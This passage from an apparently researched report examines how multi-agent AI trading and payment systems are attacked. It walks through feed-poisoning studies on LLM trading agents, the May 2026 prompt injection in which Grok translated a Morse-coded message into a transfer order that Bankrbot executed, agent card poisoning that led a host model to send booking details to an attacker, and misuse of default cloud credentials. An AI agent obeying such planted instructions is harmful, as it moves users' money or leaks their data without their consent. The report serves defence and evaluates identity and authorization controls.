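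These figures are therefore a poor guide to Ann's possible loss on X. Apple's price doesn't depend on what one trading system reads, and the simulation ignored fees and the effect of an order on the price. An attacker who picks a small company and already owns its shares can get Ann to buy at a high price, and the price will probably fall once people learn that the contract doesn't exist.

### A month of negative posts

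Na and colleagues measured how often decisions changed and how much money the changes cost. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) also measured how far each agent's opinion moved. Three analyst agents covered social media, company financials and news. They reported to a coordinator, which formed a view of the stock, and other components checked the risk and placed the order. The attacker could only add posts to the social media feed.

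For each agent, the researchers compared its numerical forecasts with and without the attack:

belief shift = (1 ÷ TN) × Σₜ Σᵢ (f_attack(i, t) − f_clean(i, t))

where f is the forecast for asset i on day t, T is the number of days and N the number of assets. With a single stock, this is just the average daily change in the forecast. A negative value means that the agent became more pessimistic.

One simulated attacker wrote positive and negative posts at random, which did not hurt returns. The other wrote only negative posts. The table shows the effect of those negative posts as their share of what the social media analyst read increased. The last three rows give the change in the month's return, in percentage points.

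| Share of posts planted | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, social media analyst | −0.78 | −1.08 | −1.20 | −1.29 | −1.41 |
| Belief shift, coordinator | −0.41 | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.59 |
| Return, one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.2 | −3.6 | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| Return, two coordinators | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Return, single agent | −5.2 | −5.6 | −5.7 | −6.2 | −5.4 |

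The coordinator moved about half as far as the analyst. It would have moved about a third as far if it had averaged the three reports with equal weight, so it may have given extra weight to the alarming social media report.

A single agent that read all the sources itself did worst. With 15% of posts planted, it lost 5.2 points, while the team with one coordinator lost 0.6. The team's advantage shrank to one point when three quarters of the posts were false.

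Sua and colleagues repeated the experiment with another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and concluded that the ranking of the layouts was stable. That conclusion holds for the Sharpe ratio, which divides return by volatility, but not for the return itself. With 75% of posts planted, the team with one coordinator lost 6.1 points and the single agent lost 4.7. The return is probably the better guide because, as the researchers acknowledge, Sharpe ratios calculated from a single month are unreliable. In some of their tests, the ratio improved under attack while the portfolio lost money.

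Two other designs did better on both models. In the first, one coordinator looked only for good signs, another looked only for bad ones, and a third combined their views. In the second, three coordinators each concentrated on a different pair of sources, and a fourth gave less weight to whichever disagreed with the rest. One of the three, presumably the one that concentrated on news and company accounts, barely changed its opinion. With GPT-4o mini, the model used in the main experiment, neither design lost more than 1.3 points at any level of poisoning.

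The experiment covers only Apple stock, from 1 November to 1 December 2021, and uses GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model whose training data may well include that month. Apple's share price rose over the period, so trading on pessimism hurt returns. Sua and colleagues point out that in a long bear market, a negative campaign might match the facts and could then cost the victim nothing or even help. They also chose how many planted posts the analyst would read, so the results don't show how hard it is to get such posts into the feed.

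### False prices and false records

A trading agent relies on news, prices and its own record of what it owns. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) corrupted these one at a time in *TradeTrap*. They tested an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools as it goes, and a procedural agent, which follows fixed stages. Each began with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US stocks for a simulated month, without fees.

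The adaptive agent earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% when the researchers added false stories, so false news left it worse off than no news. Yan and colleagues conclude that the procedural agent's fixed stages partly protected it, because it still earned 5.83%. But they do not report that agent's return with real news, which they would need to show that it resisted false news. In their other experiments, its return without an attack was only about 1%.

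In another test, the researchers replaced the MCP server that supplied the agent's prices and news with one that supplied false data. On the first day, the new server reported that Microsoft and Apple had lost about 60% of their value, and the agent spent most of its cash on them. The next day the server reported a recovery, and the agent sold everything. Both trades would have been sensible if the prices had been real. On the third day the agent made a mistake of its own. It believed it still held the Apple shares, so it decided to do nothing.

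False account records caused the largest loss. The procedural agent's records always showed that it held a certain stock, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed it to sell shares it did not own, and its debt grew as the price rose. Its $5,000 became $1,928.82. The adaptive agent's records always showed that it held none of the target stock, so it kept buying. Its return for the month was higher than before, at 9.83%, because the stock happened to rise, but it had also put much more of its money into one company.

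An attacker needs more access to mislead the agent about Ann's holdings than to plant a web page, since the agent normally gets its holdings from the broker or its own files. Ann can remove much of the risk by having her financial agent check her holdings with the broker before each order, instead of relying on its notes or the research agent. She has no equally authoritative source for X's contract, except perhaps X or its customer.

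### When extra agents dilute a false signal

Na and colleagues also compared their teams with a single agent that had the same information. They averaged results for attacks meant to cause buying, which used false news, hidden instructions or a hijacked analyst. With GPT-4.1, the single agent made the decision the attacker wanted 70.2% of the time, compared with 29.1% to 48.1% for the four teams. With Qwen3, the rates were 87.9% for the single agent and 60.1% to 82.2% for the teams.

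In both studies, each analyst on the team had its own kind of source, and the attacker usually corrupted only one. When the social media analyst turned pessimistic about Apple, the analyst that read the company's accounts had no reason to do the same. Adding more agents doesn't guarantee this variety of sources. Three research agents that use the same search engine would probably find the same false page about X and submit three reports recommending X. A majority vote would then approve the purchase unanimously, and a final agent might take the agreement as confirmation, much as a trader in 2013 might have taken thousands of retweets as confirmation.

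Separate sources also stop helping if the agents read one another's conclusions before forming their own. An analyst who repeats a colleague's claim adds no new evidence, even though it counts as another vote. The final agent can prevent some of this by asking where each claim came from and counting claims from the same source only once.

Ann's arrangement lacks this protection because her financial agent receives only one report, from one research agent, with no second opinion to weaken a false finding. Keeping research separate from trading doesn't change that. A second research agent would help only if it checked different sources, such as X's official filings or announcements by the supposed customer. For a company as obscure as X, it may find nothing, and the financial agent should then treat the lack of confirmation as a reason not to buy.

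## The theft from Grok's wallet in May 2026

On 4 May 2026 a thief took 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet belonging to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers people who tag it on the social network X. The tokens were then worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Grok held no key to the wallet and could not send a payment itself. The thief got it to post a message that a second AI system, Bankrbot, carried out as an order.

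### How a chatbot came to own a wallet

Bankrbot is the X account of Bankr, a service that lets people buy, sell and send cryptocurrency by writing to an AI agent in plain language. The service creates a wallet on Base when a user first interacts with the bot, according to CoinGlass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X*. Software from the company Privy connects the wallet to the user's X login. In effect, the X account is the credential, and Bankrbot treats any message sent to it from that account as the owner's instruction.

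Grok got a wallet without anyone at xAI having to ask for one. On 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a new token, Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and the user launched it through Bankr, according to Peaster's *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025). In Privy's account, Grok itself prompted Bankrbot to set up the wallet and launch the token. Either way, Bankr treated Grok as the token's creator, which entitled Grok to a share of the trading fees. A week later the wallet had collected more than $600,000.

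On 7 March, the wallet's first day, a user persuaded Grok to hand over about 4 ETH in fees. Bankr's pseudonymous co-founder, 0xDeployer, then announced that Bankr would stop responding to Grok. According to ForkLog, his reason was that nobody had designed Grok to look after a wallet or protect its funds.

Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi and Crypto Ecosystem Faces Considerable Threats from Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls the May 2026 theft the first documented case of prompt injection draining a live wallet. But 14 months earlier, the same wallet had paid a much smaller amount to a stranger through the same two systems.

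### The transfer of 4 May

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest account of the theft. It says the theft began with a Bankr Club Membership, a non-fungible token (NFT) that works like a membership card and reportedly expanded what the wallet could do. The attacker then posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply, which contained a payment instruction and tagged @bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and sent tokens from Grok's wallet to the attacker's address.

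Reports disagree about how the membership card got into the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* states that the attacker sent it, whereas CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found one already there. Both could be true if the attacker sent the card some time before the message. Grok would not have had to consent, since anyone can send a token to a public blockchain address.

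It is also unclear how much the card mattered. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, writes that it let the wallet bypass the usual transfer limits. But Bankr was still preparing to launch the club a week after the 2025 theft, so that theft can't have depended on a membership. Bankr may have introduced stricter limits between the two thefts, or the card may have been necessary only for a transfer this large.

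The Morse code may have helped the instruction get past Grok's safety checks, as Rivera Campos argues, although her employer, Giskard, sells tests for this kind of weakness. Asking for a translation also helped the attacker, because a translation is supposed to keep everything, including the amount and the recipient, while a summary might have dropped the planted instruction.

The tag then turned the translation into a command. Similarly, a mention could start the second agent in the Google repository that Pillar Security examined.

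### What the blockchain shows

Crypto News Live's *How a Free NFT Drained $174K From Grok's Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that Basescan, a public website for looking up transactions on Base, shows exactly 3,000,000,000 DRB moving from Grok's wallet to the attacker's address. Bankrbot also announced the transfer on X. Anyone could use the same public transaction records to check when the membership card arrived and where the stolen tokens went.

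A blockchain doesn't record why a wallet made a payment, so investigators depend on the posts on X. The most important post, the attacker's message, had disappeared before CryptoSlate could read it, and the attacker's account vanished within minutes of the transfer. Descriptions of the message therefore vary. Most mention Morse code, some also mention other odd formatting, and Crowdfund Insider refers to commands hidden in a coding query. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* sensibly puts "reportedly" or "allegedly" in front of nearly every step.

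Bankr's own statement is better evidence of the cause. The company said that "a prompt-injection exploit got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr", and it was in a position to know what instruction its agent had received. It had a reason to blame Grok, but it also admitted a mistake, which makes its account more believable. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Grok relayed an order it should not have. The exact wording of the attack, and how much the disguise contributed, are much less certain.

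Bankr also said that it did not hold the wallet's keys and that xAI had no administrator for the wallet. This is relevant to who was responsible, but it did not protect the money, because Bankrbot could get a transaction signed whenever it accepted an instruction from Grok's account. An attacker who could influence Grok's replies therefore did not need a key.

### The sum and what came back

The number of tokens is known, but estimates of their value differ:

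- BeInCrypto gives roughly $150,000 in its summary and nearly $174,000 in the body of the article.
- Crypto News Live quotes $184,530 from Basescan.
- CryptoSlate's range is $155,000 to $200,000.
- OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated entry, gives both $150,000–$200,000 and $155,000–$180,000.
- Crowdfund Insider has the highest figure, about $204,000.

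Each token was worth a tiny fraction of a cent, so a small change in price greatly changes the total loss. At $0.00005 per token the wallet lost $150,000, and at $0.000068 it lost $204,000.

The theft also pushed down the price of DRB, because the attacker quickly transferred the tokens to another wallet and sold them. ThreatCluster's *AI Prompt Injection Attack Drains $200K from Grok Wallet* reports that DRB temporarily fell by 40% before it stabilized. That page is an automated summary of other reports, and Rivera Campos mentions only short-term volatility, so the figure is uncertain. If the figure is about right, the attacker probably received much less than the tokens were worth before the sale. Other holders who sold during the fall would have lost money too, although the attacker never touched their wallets.

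0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. On the estimates above, that 20% was worth about $30,000 to $40,000. Some reports described it as an informal bug bounty, a reward for reporting a security flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejected this and called the incident outright theft. It said that the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If so, an attacker who stayed anonymous could have kept all the money.

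### The safeguard that Bankr lost

After the 2025 theft, Bankr added a rule to its agent's code that made it ignore Grok's replies. 0xDeployer later said the rule was meant to prevent chains of prompt injection from one language model to another. Bankr left the rule out when it later rewrote the agent.

This mistake is easy to make because the new agent would have worked properly in any test with ordinary customers. The missing rule mattered only when Grok gave the order. An unrelated change had made Tymshare's compiler unsafe in much the same way, although the engineers there had added a power rather than removing a protection as Bankr's engineers did.

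Bankr has since put a stronger block on Grok's account. It also told owners of agent wallets that they can restrict their API keys (the credentials that let software give Bankr orders directly) to certain network addresses, limit what each key may do, or stop Bankr from acting on replies on X.

Restrictions on API keys would not have prevented the theft, because the order arrived in a public reply. Switching off replies would have prevented it, but an owner has to choose that setting, and by Bankr's account nobody at xAI was looking after Grok's wallet. The block on Grok doesn't depend on an owner, but it covers only that chatbot. Another chatbot that has a Bankr wallet and repeats what strangers ask it to say could be used in the same way until Bankr blocks it too.

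### The fourteen wallets

About two weeks later, on 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. The company suspended swaps, transfers and token launches, and promised to reimburse everyone affected. Several reports linked this incident to the first.

The total loss was unclear. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* puts it at $170,000 or more. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*, some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and three addresses linked to the attacker together held $440,000, some of which may have come from elsewhere.

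The link to agents comes mainly from a post by Yu Xian, a founder of the security firm SlowMist. It described a social engineering attack on "the trust layer between automated agents", specifically Grok and Bankrbot. Bitcoinist presents this as Yu's own finding, but in the post, which The Merkle reproduces, he attributes the explanation to a reply from @bankrbot. Bankr's staff make announcements from that account, but BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* notes that the platform itself operates as an AI agent that takes written commands. The explanation could therefore have come from a language model that had read about the 4 May theft, rather than from someone who had investigated the new one. The Merkle adds that the attacker used encoded messages such as Morse code, but the only evidence it offers is Yu's post, which does not mention them.

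The explanation is doubtful. Bankr ties each wallet to one X account, so a trick that controls Grok's replies should give access only to Grok's wallet. To empty 14 others, the attacker would have needed another flaw, one that let Grok spend other people's money. Bankr had also said after the first theft that it was blocking Grok again.

The victims' experiences point more towards stolen keys. Austen Allred, a technology entrepreneur, lost the ether in a wallet connected to one of his projects. He saw no sign that anyone had logged into his Bankr account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the private keys in another way. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers and phones for malware. This advice fits a stolen key, though a cautious company might also give it before knowing the cause. The cause had not been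 established in May, and the incident is not good evidence that one agent misled another.

### Grok's wallet and Ann's account

The theft of 4 May differs slightly from the case of Ann's two agents, but it confirms the central worry about them. An attacker with no credentials got one AI system to write something that led another to move real money, without anyone stealing a key or breaking into Bankrbot.

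| | Grok's wallet | Ann's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wrote | A message to Grok | A web page that the research agent reads |
| What the first agent passed on | An order to pay | A report that favours X |
| Why the second agent acted | The order came from the account that owned the wallet | The report seemed to give a reason to buy |
| What the attacker gained | The tokens themselves | A possible rise in the price of X |
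| Who could see the message | Anyone on X | Only someone who reads the agents' logs |

The largest difference from Ann's case is the authority of the agent that sent the message. Ann's research agent can only supply reasons to buy, whereas Grok's account owned the wallet, and under Bankr's rules its replies were valid orders. Bankrbot received an instruction from the right account, not information that it mistook for one. A stranger had chosen the words, which made Grok a confused deputy in Hardy's terms, but Bankrbot had no way to detect this.

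The theft is therefore weak evidence about how readily a financial agent will act on a research report. The acceptance step in the four-step chain was close to certain once Bankr had dropped its block. Ann would create a similar situation if she told her financial agent to carry out any order the research agent sent.

As far as Bankr's statements show, Bankrbot gave Grok the same trust as any other customer, and did not trust it because it was another AI. That trust is reasonable for a person, who normally decides what to post, but not for a chatbot that will translate a stranger's message and publish the result under its own name. The old block reflected this difference.

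A transfer is also simpler to profit from than a trade. The thief received the tokens directly and could sell them at once. An attacker who gets Ann to buy X needs the price to rise, and Ann would still have the shares, even if she overpaid. But the transfer left a public trail to one address, and DRB holders apparently identified the person behind it. Tracing Ann's order would lead to whoever sold her the shares, and the attacker could be one of many people who had bought X the day before.

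The public setting also helped because Grok's reply and Bankrbot's announcement appeared on X, where people noticed them almost immediately. The messages between Ann's agents are private, so if the purchase went through without her approval, she might not learn of it until she next looked at her account.

The attack on Grok's wallet seems to have required wider permissions, which the attacker could obtain by sending the wallet a gift. Holding new permissions until the owner confirmed them might have stopped the theft before Grok saw the message. But Ann has already given her financial agent the right to buy shares, so an attacker would not need to change her settings.

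## Verifying the sender and narrowing the credentials

Bankrbot correctly identified the account that ordered the transfer from Grok's wallet, but the thief still got the tokens. Even if Ann's agents used much stronger identity checks than Bankr did, the purchase of X could still pass all of them.

Four things can go wrong in Ann's case. An impostor could pose as one of her agents. Her real research agent could become a subverted partner and send a report that an attacker has influenced. The financial agent could make an unrequested trade, such as buying X when Ann wanted only a briefing. It could also make a bad trade within the request, for instance if Ann told it to buy on contract news and somebody invented the contract. Most identity controls deal with the impostor, and a few can also block the unrequested trade.

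### Ann's purchase, hop by hop

Suppose Ann's setup follows the current standards carefully. Her research agent opens the attacker's page over HTTPS, and the site presents a genuine certificate, because the attacker either owns the domain or has posted a comment on someone else's site. This proves that the page came from that domain and that nobody changed it on the way.

Before the financial agent requests the research over A2A, it reads the research agent's card, which gives that agent's address, and checks the card's signature. It sends its own credential with the request, because A2A requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request. The report comes back over the same encrypted connection. A2A's optional signature covers the card but not the report, so the financial agent relies on the connection to know who sent the report.

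A2A also follows a principle of "opaque execution", under which agents work together without showing one another their reasoning, plans or tools. This lets companies keep their methods private, but the financial agent learns which pages the claim about X is based on only if the report lists them.

Next, the financial agent calls the broker's MCP server with the token that Ann approved when she connected the two. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both MCP and A2A, an authorization server establishes who the user is and what they have granted, and the MCP server then checks the token, including its audience (the service it is for) and its scope (the actions it allows). Ann's token is for this server and allows trading, so the call passes.

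Finally, the MCP server sends the order to the broker's trading system. It is not allowed to forward Ann's token, so it gets a separate one for this step.

| Step | What vouches for the sender | What the receiver can confirm | What the receiver can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page to research agent | The site's certificate | The page came from that domain unaltered | Whether the page is true |
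| Research agent to financial agent | The research agent's certificate and signed card | The report came from Ann's research agent | What influenced the report |
| Financial agent to broker's MCP server | Ann's token | Ann let this agent trade | Whether she wanted this trade |
| MCP server to trading system | A second token for this step | An approved server is acting for Ann | Why anyone chose X |

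Each check establishes who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. The attacker influenced the report before the research agent sent it, by changing what that agent read. The purchase also conflicts with Ann's request for a briefing, but only the financial agent received that request, so the broker has nothing to compare the order with.

### Certificates for programs

In ordinary TLS, the protocol that secures HTTPS, only the server proves its identity. It presents a certificate signed by an authority that the client trusts and shows that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS the client does the same, so each program can verify the other's identity. Tyk's *A2A security* lists mutual TLS among the schemes that an agent can specify on its card.

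Workload identity can supply the certificates. The platform that runs the agents checks which program has started and where, then gives it a certificate that expires soon, often within hours. Developers don't need to keep a long-lived password in a configuration file where an attacker might find it.

These measures stop a stranger from sending the financial agent a report under the research agent's name, because the stranger lacks the private key. They don't help if the attacker's page subverts Ann's research agent, because it is still the same program with the same key after reading the page.

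### Signed agent cards

A certificate helps only if the financial agent has an expected identity to check it against, and over A2A that identity usually comes from the card. To sign a card, the publisher puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that copies with the same content match. The publisher then signs the result with a private key. The client puts its own copy into the same form and checks the signature with the public key.

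Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. The signature check catches this because the altered card no longer matches its signature. Ghumare points out that even when a signature is valid, the client must still decide whether to give work to the organization behind the key.

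That decision is easy to overlook, because a card can also give the address of the public key. A client that accepts a key from any address would accept a card that the attacker wrote and signed. The signature check identifies Ann's research agent only if the financial agent already has the right key, or knows where the research agent's operator publishes it.

Signing is also optional for publishers under A2A, which recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the AG2 agent framework, describes both signing and verification as opt-in, so a developer who turns on neither gets no protection from them. Ann has a simpler option because she uses only one research agent. A2A lets her enter its address in the financial agent's configuration, so the financial agent has no reason to look for others.

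### A card that carries the attack

Keysight demonstrated agent card poisoning in a simulated hotel booking. A host agent stored the cards of remote agents before any user contacted it, and one card had malicious instructions in its description. When a user asked for a room and supplied a name, travel dates and payment card details, the host put the request, its list of tools and all the stored agent cards into its model's prompt. The model produced a plan that first sent the user's details to an address the attacker controlled and then passed the booking to the hotel agent as usual, which would make the theft hard for the user to notice.

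The prompt contained every stored card, so a poisoned card might influence the model even if the host chose a different agent. A signature would not have helped, because it would only have shown that the card was unaltered since signing, and the attacker who wrote the card could also have signed it.

Keysight gives no success rate and does not name the model, and its article presents a product that simulates the attack. The test therefore shows that the attack can work, but not how often. The host's tools also let it send data to any web address and run Python code. Restricting the host to approved addresses would have blocked the transfer to the attacker's server.

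If Ann's financial agent searched for research agents itself, it would read strangers' cards with access to a trading tool, and a card could try to get it to buy X immediately. A separate agent with no credentials could read the cards and choose, so that a malicious card could at worst win the attacker the research job.

### Acting for Ann or acting as Ann

Ann's token for the broker uses OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize a program without giving it their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines how a program can exchange one token for another. For example, the broker's MCP server sends the authorization server the token it received from Ann's agent and a token that identifies the MCP server. The authorization server returns a new token for the trading system.

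The new token can express either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation it names only Ann, and the trading system cannot distinguish the caller from her. With delegation it names both Ann and the program acting for her. In plain words, a delegation token for her order might contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| On behalf of | Ann |
| Acting now | The broker's MCP server |
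| Acted earlier | Ann's financial agent |
| Valid at | The broker's trading system |
| Allows | Placing orders |
| Expires in | 60 seconds |

Delegation serves Ann better if she disputes the order, because the record shows that her agent placed it. Many systems lose this information. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) describes a typical case in which one agent hands a task to another over A2A, and the task then leads to an MCP call. After those two hops, a gateway often calls the final service under its own name, so the log shows only the gateway, and the gateway's permissions apply instead of the user's. In Trent's example, an agent can export 50,000 customer records because the shared account has permission to.

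Even a full record is of limited use in stopping an order. The standard requires the receiving service to base its access decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. In the example above, the trading system could not refuse the order on the grounds that an AI agent had acted earlier. A broker that wants stricter rules for agents has to apply them at the MCP server or when it issues the token. The research agent does not appear in the record because it never held Ann's authority.

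The exchange also doesn't firmly link the new token to the old one. If Ann revokes her financial agent's access, tokens already derived from it may keep working until they expire, which is a good reason to give them a short lifetime, such as a minute.

### Tokens that work in only one place

Suppose Ann also connects her financial agent to a charting service over MCP, and the service turns out to be hostile. If the token her agent sends to the charting service also worked at the broker, the service could use it to place orders.

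The July 2026 revision of MCP limits where credentials can be used. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and requires each server to reject tokens issued for anyone else. A server that calls another service must get a separate token rather than pass on the one it received. The revision's list of changes, in Model Context Protocol (2026), adds that credentials identifying the client software must not be reused with a different authorization server.

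These rules would not have stopped the Drift thieves, because the stolen tokens were valid at Salesforce, where the thieves used them. A token tied to a private key would have been harder to misuse, because the thieves would also have needed the key.

The same MCP document's section on the confused deputy covers a narrower problem than Hardy's. Some MCP servers stand between many clients and one outside service, and an attacker could use a stolen authorization code to get a token that the user never approved. The server must therefore ask the user to approve each new client. A broker could follow this rule and still receive the order for X, because Ann did approve her financial agent.

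Supporting MCP does not guarantee even these protections, because authorization remains optional in the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The specification also forbids a server to forward the user's token but does not define how the server should act for the user instead, so companies improvise, according to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026). One broker might use delegation and another might call its trading system under a shared account, and both would comply with the specification.

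### A token for the briefing

The financial agent could buy X during a briefing only because it held a token that allowed trading. Ann could instead give it a read-only token for briefings and a trading token when she wants a trade. In Unit 42's second test, the user asked only for news. If the financial agent had held a read-only token, the brokerage would have rejected its purchase of 10 shares, however persuasive the research assistant's messages were.

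This works only if something other than the model decides which token the agent gets, such as a button that Ann presses. If the agent can request trading rights itself, a poisoned report can prompt it to do so. MCP supports such requests through step-up authorization. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision clarifies that a client should keep the scopes it requested earlier when it asks for more. This prevents an agent from losing one permission when it gains another, but it also lets permissions accumulate. An agent that traded on Monday might still hold trading rights when it reads the news on Tuesday. Starting each briefing with a fresh read-only token would avoid this.

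Read-only tokens can't protect a financial agent that has a standing instruction to buy on contract news, because it must be able to trade whenever it reads the news.

Ann could narrow the token further by binding it to a single transaction. Such a token might allow the purchase of 10 shares of one company for at most $50, and the broker would reject anything else. The OAuth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, has also been working on Transaction Tokens, which keep the details of a request fixed while it passes between services inside a company.

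Binding a token to an order prevents changes to the order's details once they are set, so it matters who sets them. If Ann approves the details herself, her agent cannot use the token for a trade she didn't request. But the token only prevents changes to the attacker's order if the financial agent fills in the details after reading a poisoned report.

### Default permissions on Vertex AI

Ann's division of labour relies on her research agent having no authority worth stealing. But the platform that runs the agent may have given it some, even if Ann never did.

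Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes such a case on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building and running agents. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that asked the metadata service for the agent's credentials, much as Thompson had made Capital One's firewall do. The agent ran under an account that Google creates and manages. With the stolen credentials, the researchers could read everything in the project's storage buckets, although the agent didn't need that access. They could also download restricted software images that Google uses to run the service.

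The token's scopes were also broad. They covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not edit them. But to reach that data, an agent would also have needed permissions from a separate Google system, which Google did not grant by default. The excessive scopes therefore did not give an agent access on their own, but a later mistake could have made them exploitable.

If both of Ann's agents ran in one such project and the financial agent kept her brokerage token in a storage bucket, the research agent could have read it. Only their lists of tools would then have separated the two agents. However, the Unit 42 researchers wrote the malicious agent themselves. An outside attacker would have had to persuade the victim to deploy one, or take over an agent with a suitable tool.

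Google responded by documenting more clearly how the platform uses these accounts. It recommends that customers replace the default account with their own and grant it only the permissions the agent needs. It also confirmed that the default account could not alter the production images, which ruled out an attack on other customers by that route. Ann could also run the two agents in separate projects, so that one mistake does not connect them.

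### Mandates signed by the user

Payment systems are designed on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy". Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address this problem. In AP2, the user's authorization is a mandate, a signed digital record that anyone with the right key can check. A Checkout Mandate describing the goods goes to the merchant, and a Payment Mandate describing the payment goes to the companies that process it.

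Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorizes one final purchase at a fixed amount. An open mandate sets conditions, such as a budget, for a purchase that the agent will complete later without the user. The agent then looks for a suitable purchase and closes the mandate itself.

UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026), which applies mandates to online shopping, also requires the business to sign its prices and items, and the shopping platform to prove that the user authorized that exact purchase. PayPal explains that the Payment Mandate lets banks and card networks see that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

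AP2's initial version covers payments such as card purchases, not share orders, but a broker could adopt the same idea. With a closed mandate, Ann would sign an order for 10 shares of X on her phone before the broker accepted it. The broker would reject an unrequested trade because she had not signed it, but she might still sign a bad trade if the same false report had convinced her.

With an open mandate, Ann might authorize an investment of up to $500 in small shipping companies that announce new contracts. The broker could check the amount, and probably the industry. It could not easily check whether X had really won a contract, so it would rely on the financial agent for that, and a false finding would satisfy the condition. The mandate would still cap Ann's loss at $500.

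Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, expects mandates to help resolve disputes because they provide evidence of what the user approved. The lack of a mandate would support Ann's complaint if her agent bought something she never authorized. But if it bought X on false news, her signature would show that the purchase was within her instructions, and she might find it harder to recover the money.

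An attacker could also target the wording of an open mandate. If the financial agent drafts the mandate for Ann after reading a poisoned report, it might suggest a higher limit or a category that suits X, and she might sign it. It would be safer for Ann to set the conditions in an ordinary form before the agent reads anything from outside. The agent also must not have access to her signing key, because it could then approve its own orders in her name.

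### What each control stops

| Control | Impostor | Subverted partner | Unrequested trade | Bad trade within the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS and workload identity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signed card, checked against a known key | Yes | No | No | No |
| Token exchange with delegation | Partly, if the caller has to prove its identity | No | No, but the record names the agent | No |
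| Tokens for one server, never passed on | Yes, if the token came from another service | No | No | No |
| Read-only token for briefings | No | No, but it can't cause a trade in a briefing | Yes, during briefings | No |
| Token for a single order | Limits a thief to that order | No | Yes, if Ann sets the details | No |
| Closed mandate | Yes, without Ann's key | No, but Ann can refuse the order | Yes | Only if Ann spots the problem |
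| Open mandate | Yes, without Ann's key | No, but it caps the loss | Yes, outside its conditions | No, but it caps the loss |

The table covers the case where the subverted partner is Ann's own research agent. The results are the same if she hires a hostile research agent from a marketplace, because its certificate and signed card can be genuine. Checking its identity might still help her find its operator after an attack.

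A control can block a trade Ann didn't request if it gives the broker some indication of what she wanted. A read-only token indicates only that she didn't want any trade. A mandate gives more detail, but that detail doesn't help if the mandate misstates what she wanted.

### The standards in late 2026

According to Waxell, a software vendor, A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026, which added signed cards, among other things. By the end of September, A2A had joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Having both protocols under one organization may make it easier to agree on how they should connect, but, as Trent argues, it does not by itself carry Ann's identity from one protocol to the other.

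Ghumare notes that A2A still has no standard registry where a client could look up reputable agents. According to Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), the July revision of MCP leaves agent identity, authorization of individual requests, delegation and audit to its users. Tigera is a security vendor, but its list is consistent with the improvised delegation that tianpan.co describes.

Some proposals would fill these gaps. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes that every token separately identify the software that made the request, the user who authorized it and the agent that acted. At present, systems record agents in different ways, or services have to guess the agent from the software's name. The proposal also covers Transaction Tokens and tokens tied to a private key. IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026) covers agents that start other agents. According to the draft,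 no current standard specifies how a service can verify where the second agent came from, or whether its permissions have grown along the way. This would matter to Ann if her financial agent started a helper to place orders. Both documents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which have no official standing until the IETF adopts them.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. Work on mandates has moved to the FIDO Alliance, to which Google contributed AP2 and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related framework for proving what a user approved.

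Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the identity company Gluu, thinks authenticating software is mostly a solved problem and authorization is harder. In a talk described in Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, he argued that every service should check requests against its own policy, because a single check at a gateway implies that everything behind it is trustworthy. Under such a policy, Ann's broker could consider the size of the order or her usual investments as well as her token. But the broker would need a reliable record of her request to recognize that she had asked only for a briefing. Of the mechanisms above, only a mandate comes close to providing one.

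## Stopping research output from acting as an instruction

Ann's broker never receives the research report, so it can't check what led the financial agent to place an order. The financial agent does receive the report, so a defence there can either remove text it judges suspicious or restrict what the report may affect, however the attacker words it.

### Filters and checks on the task

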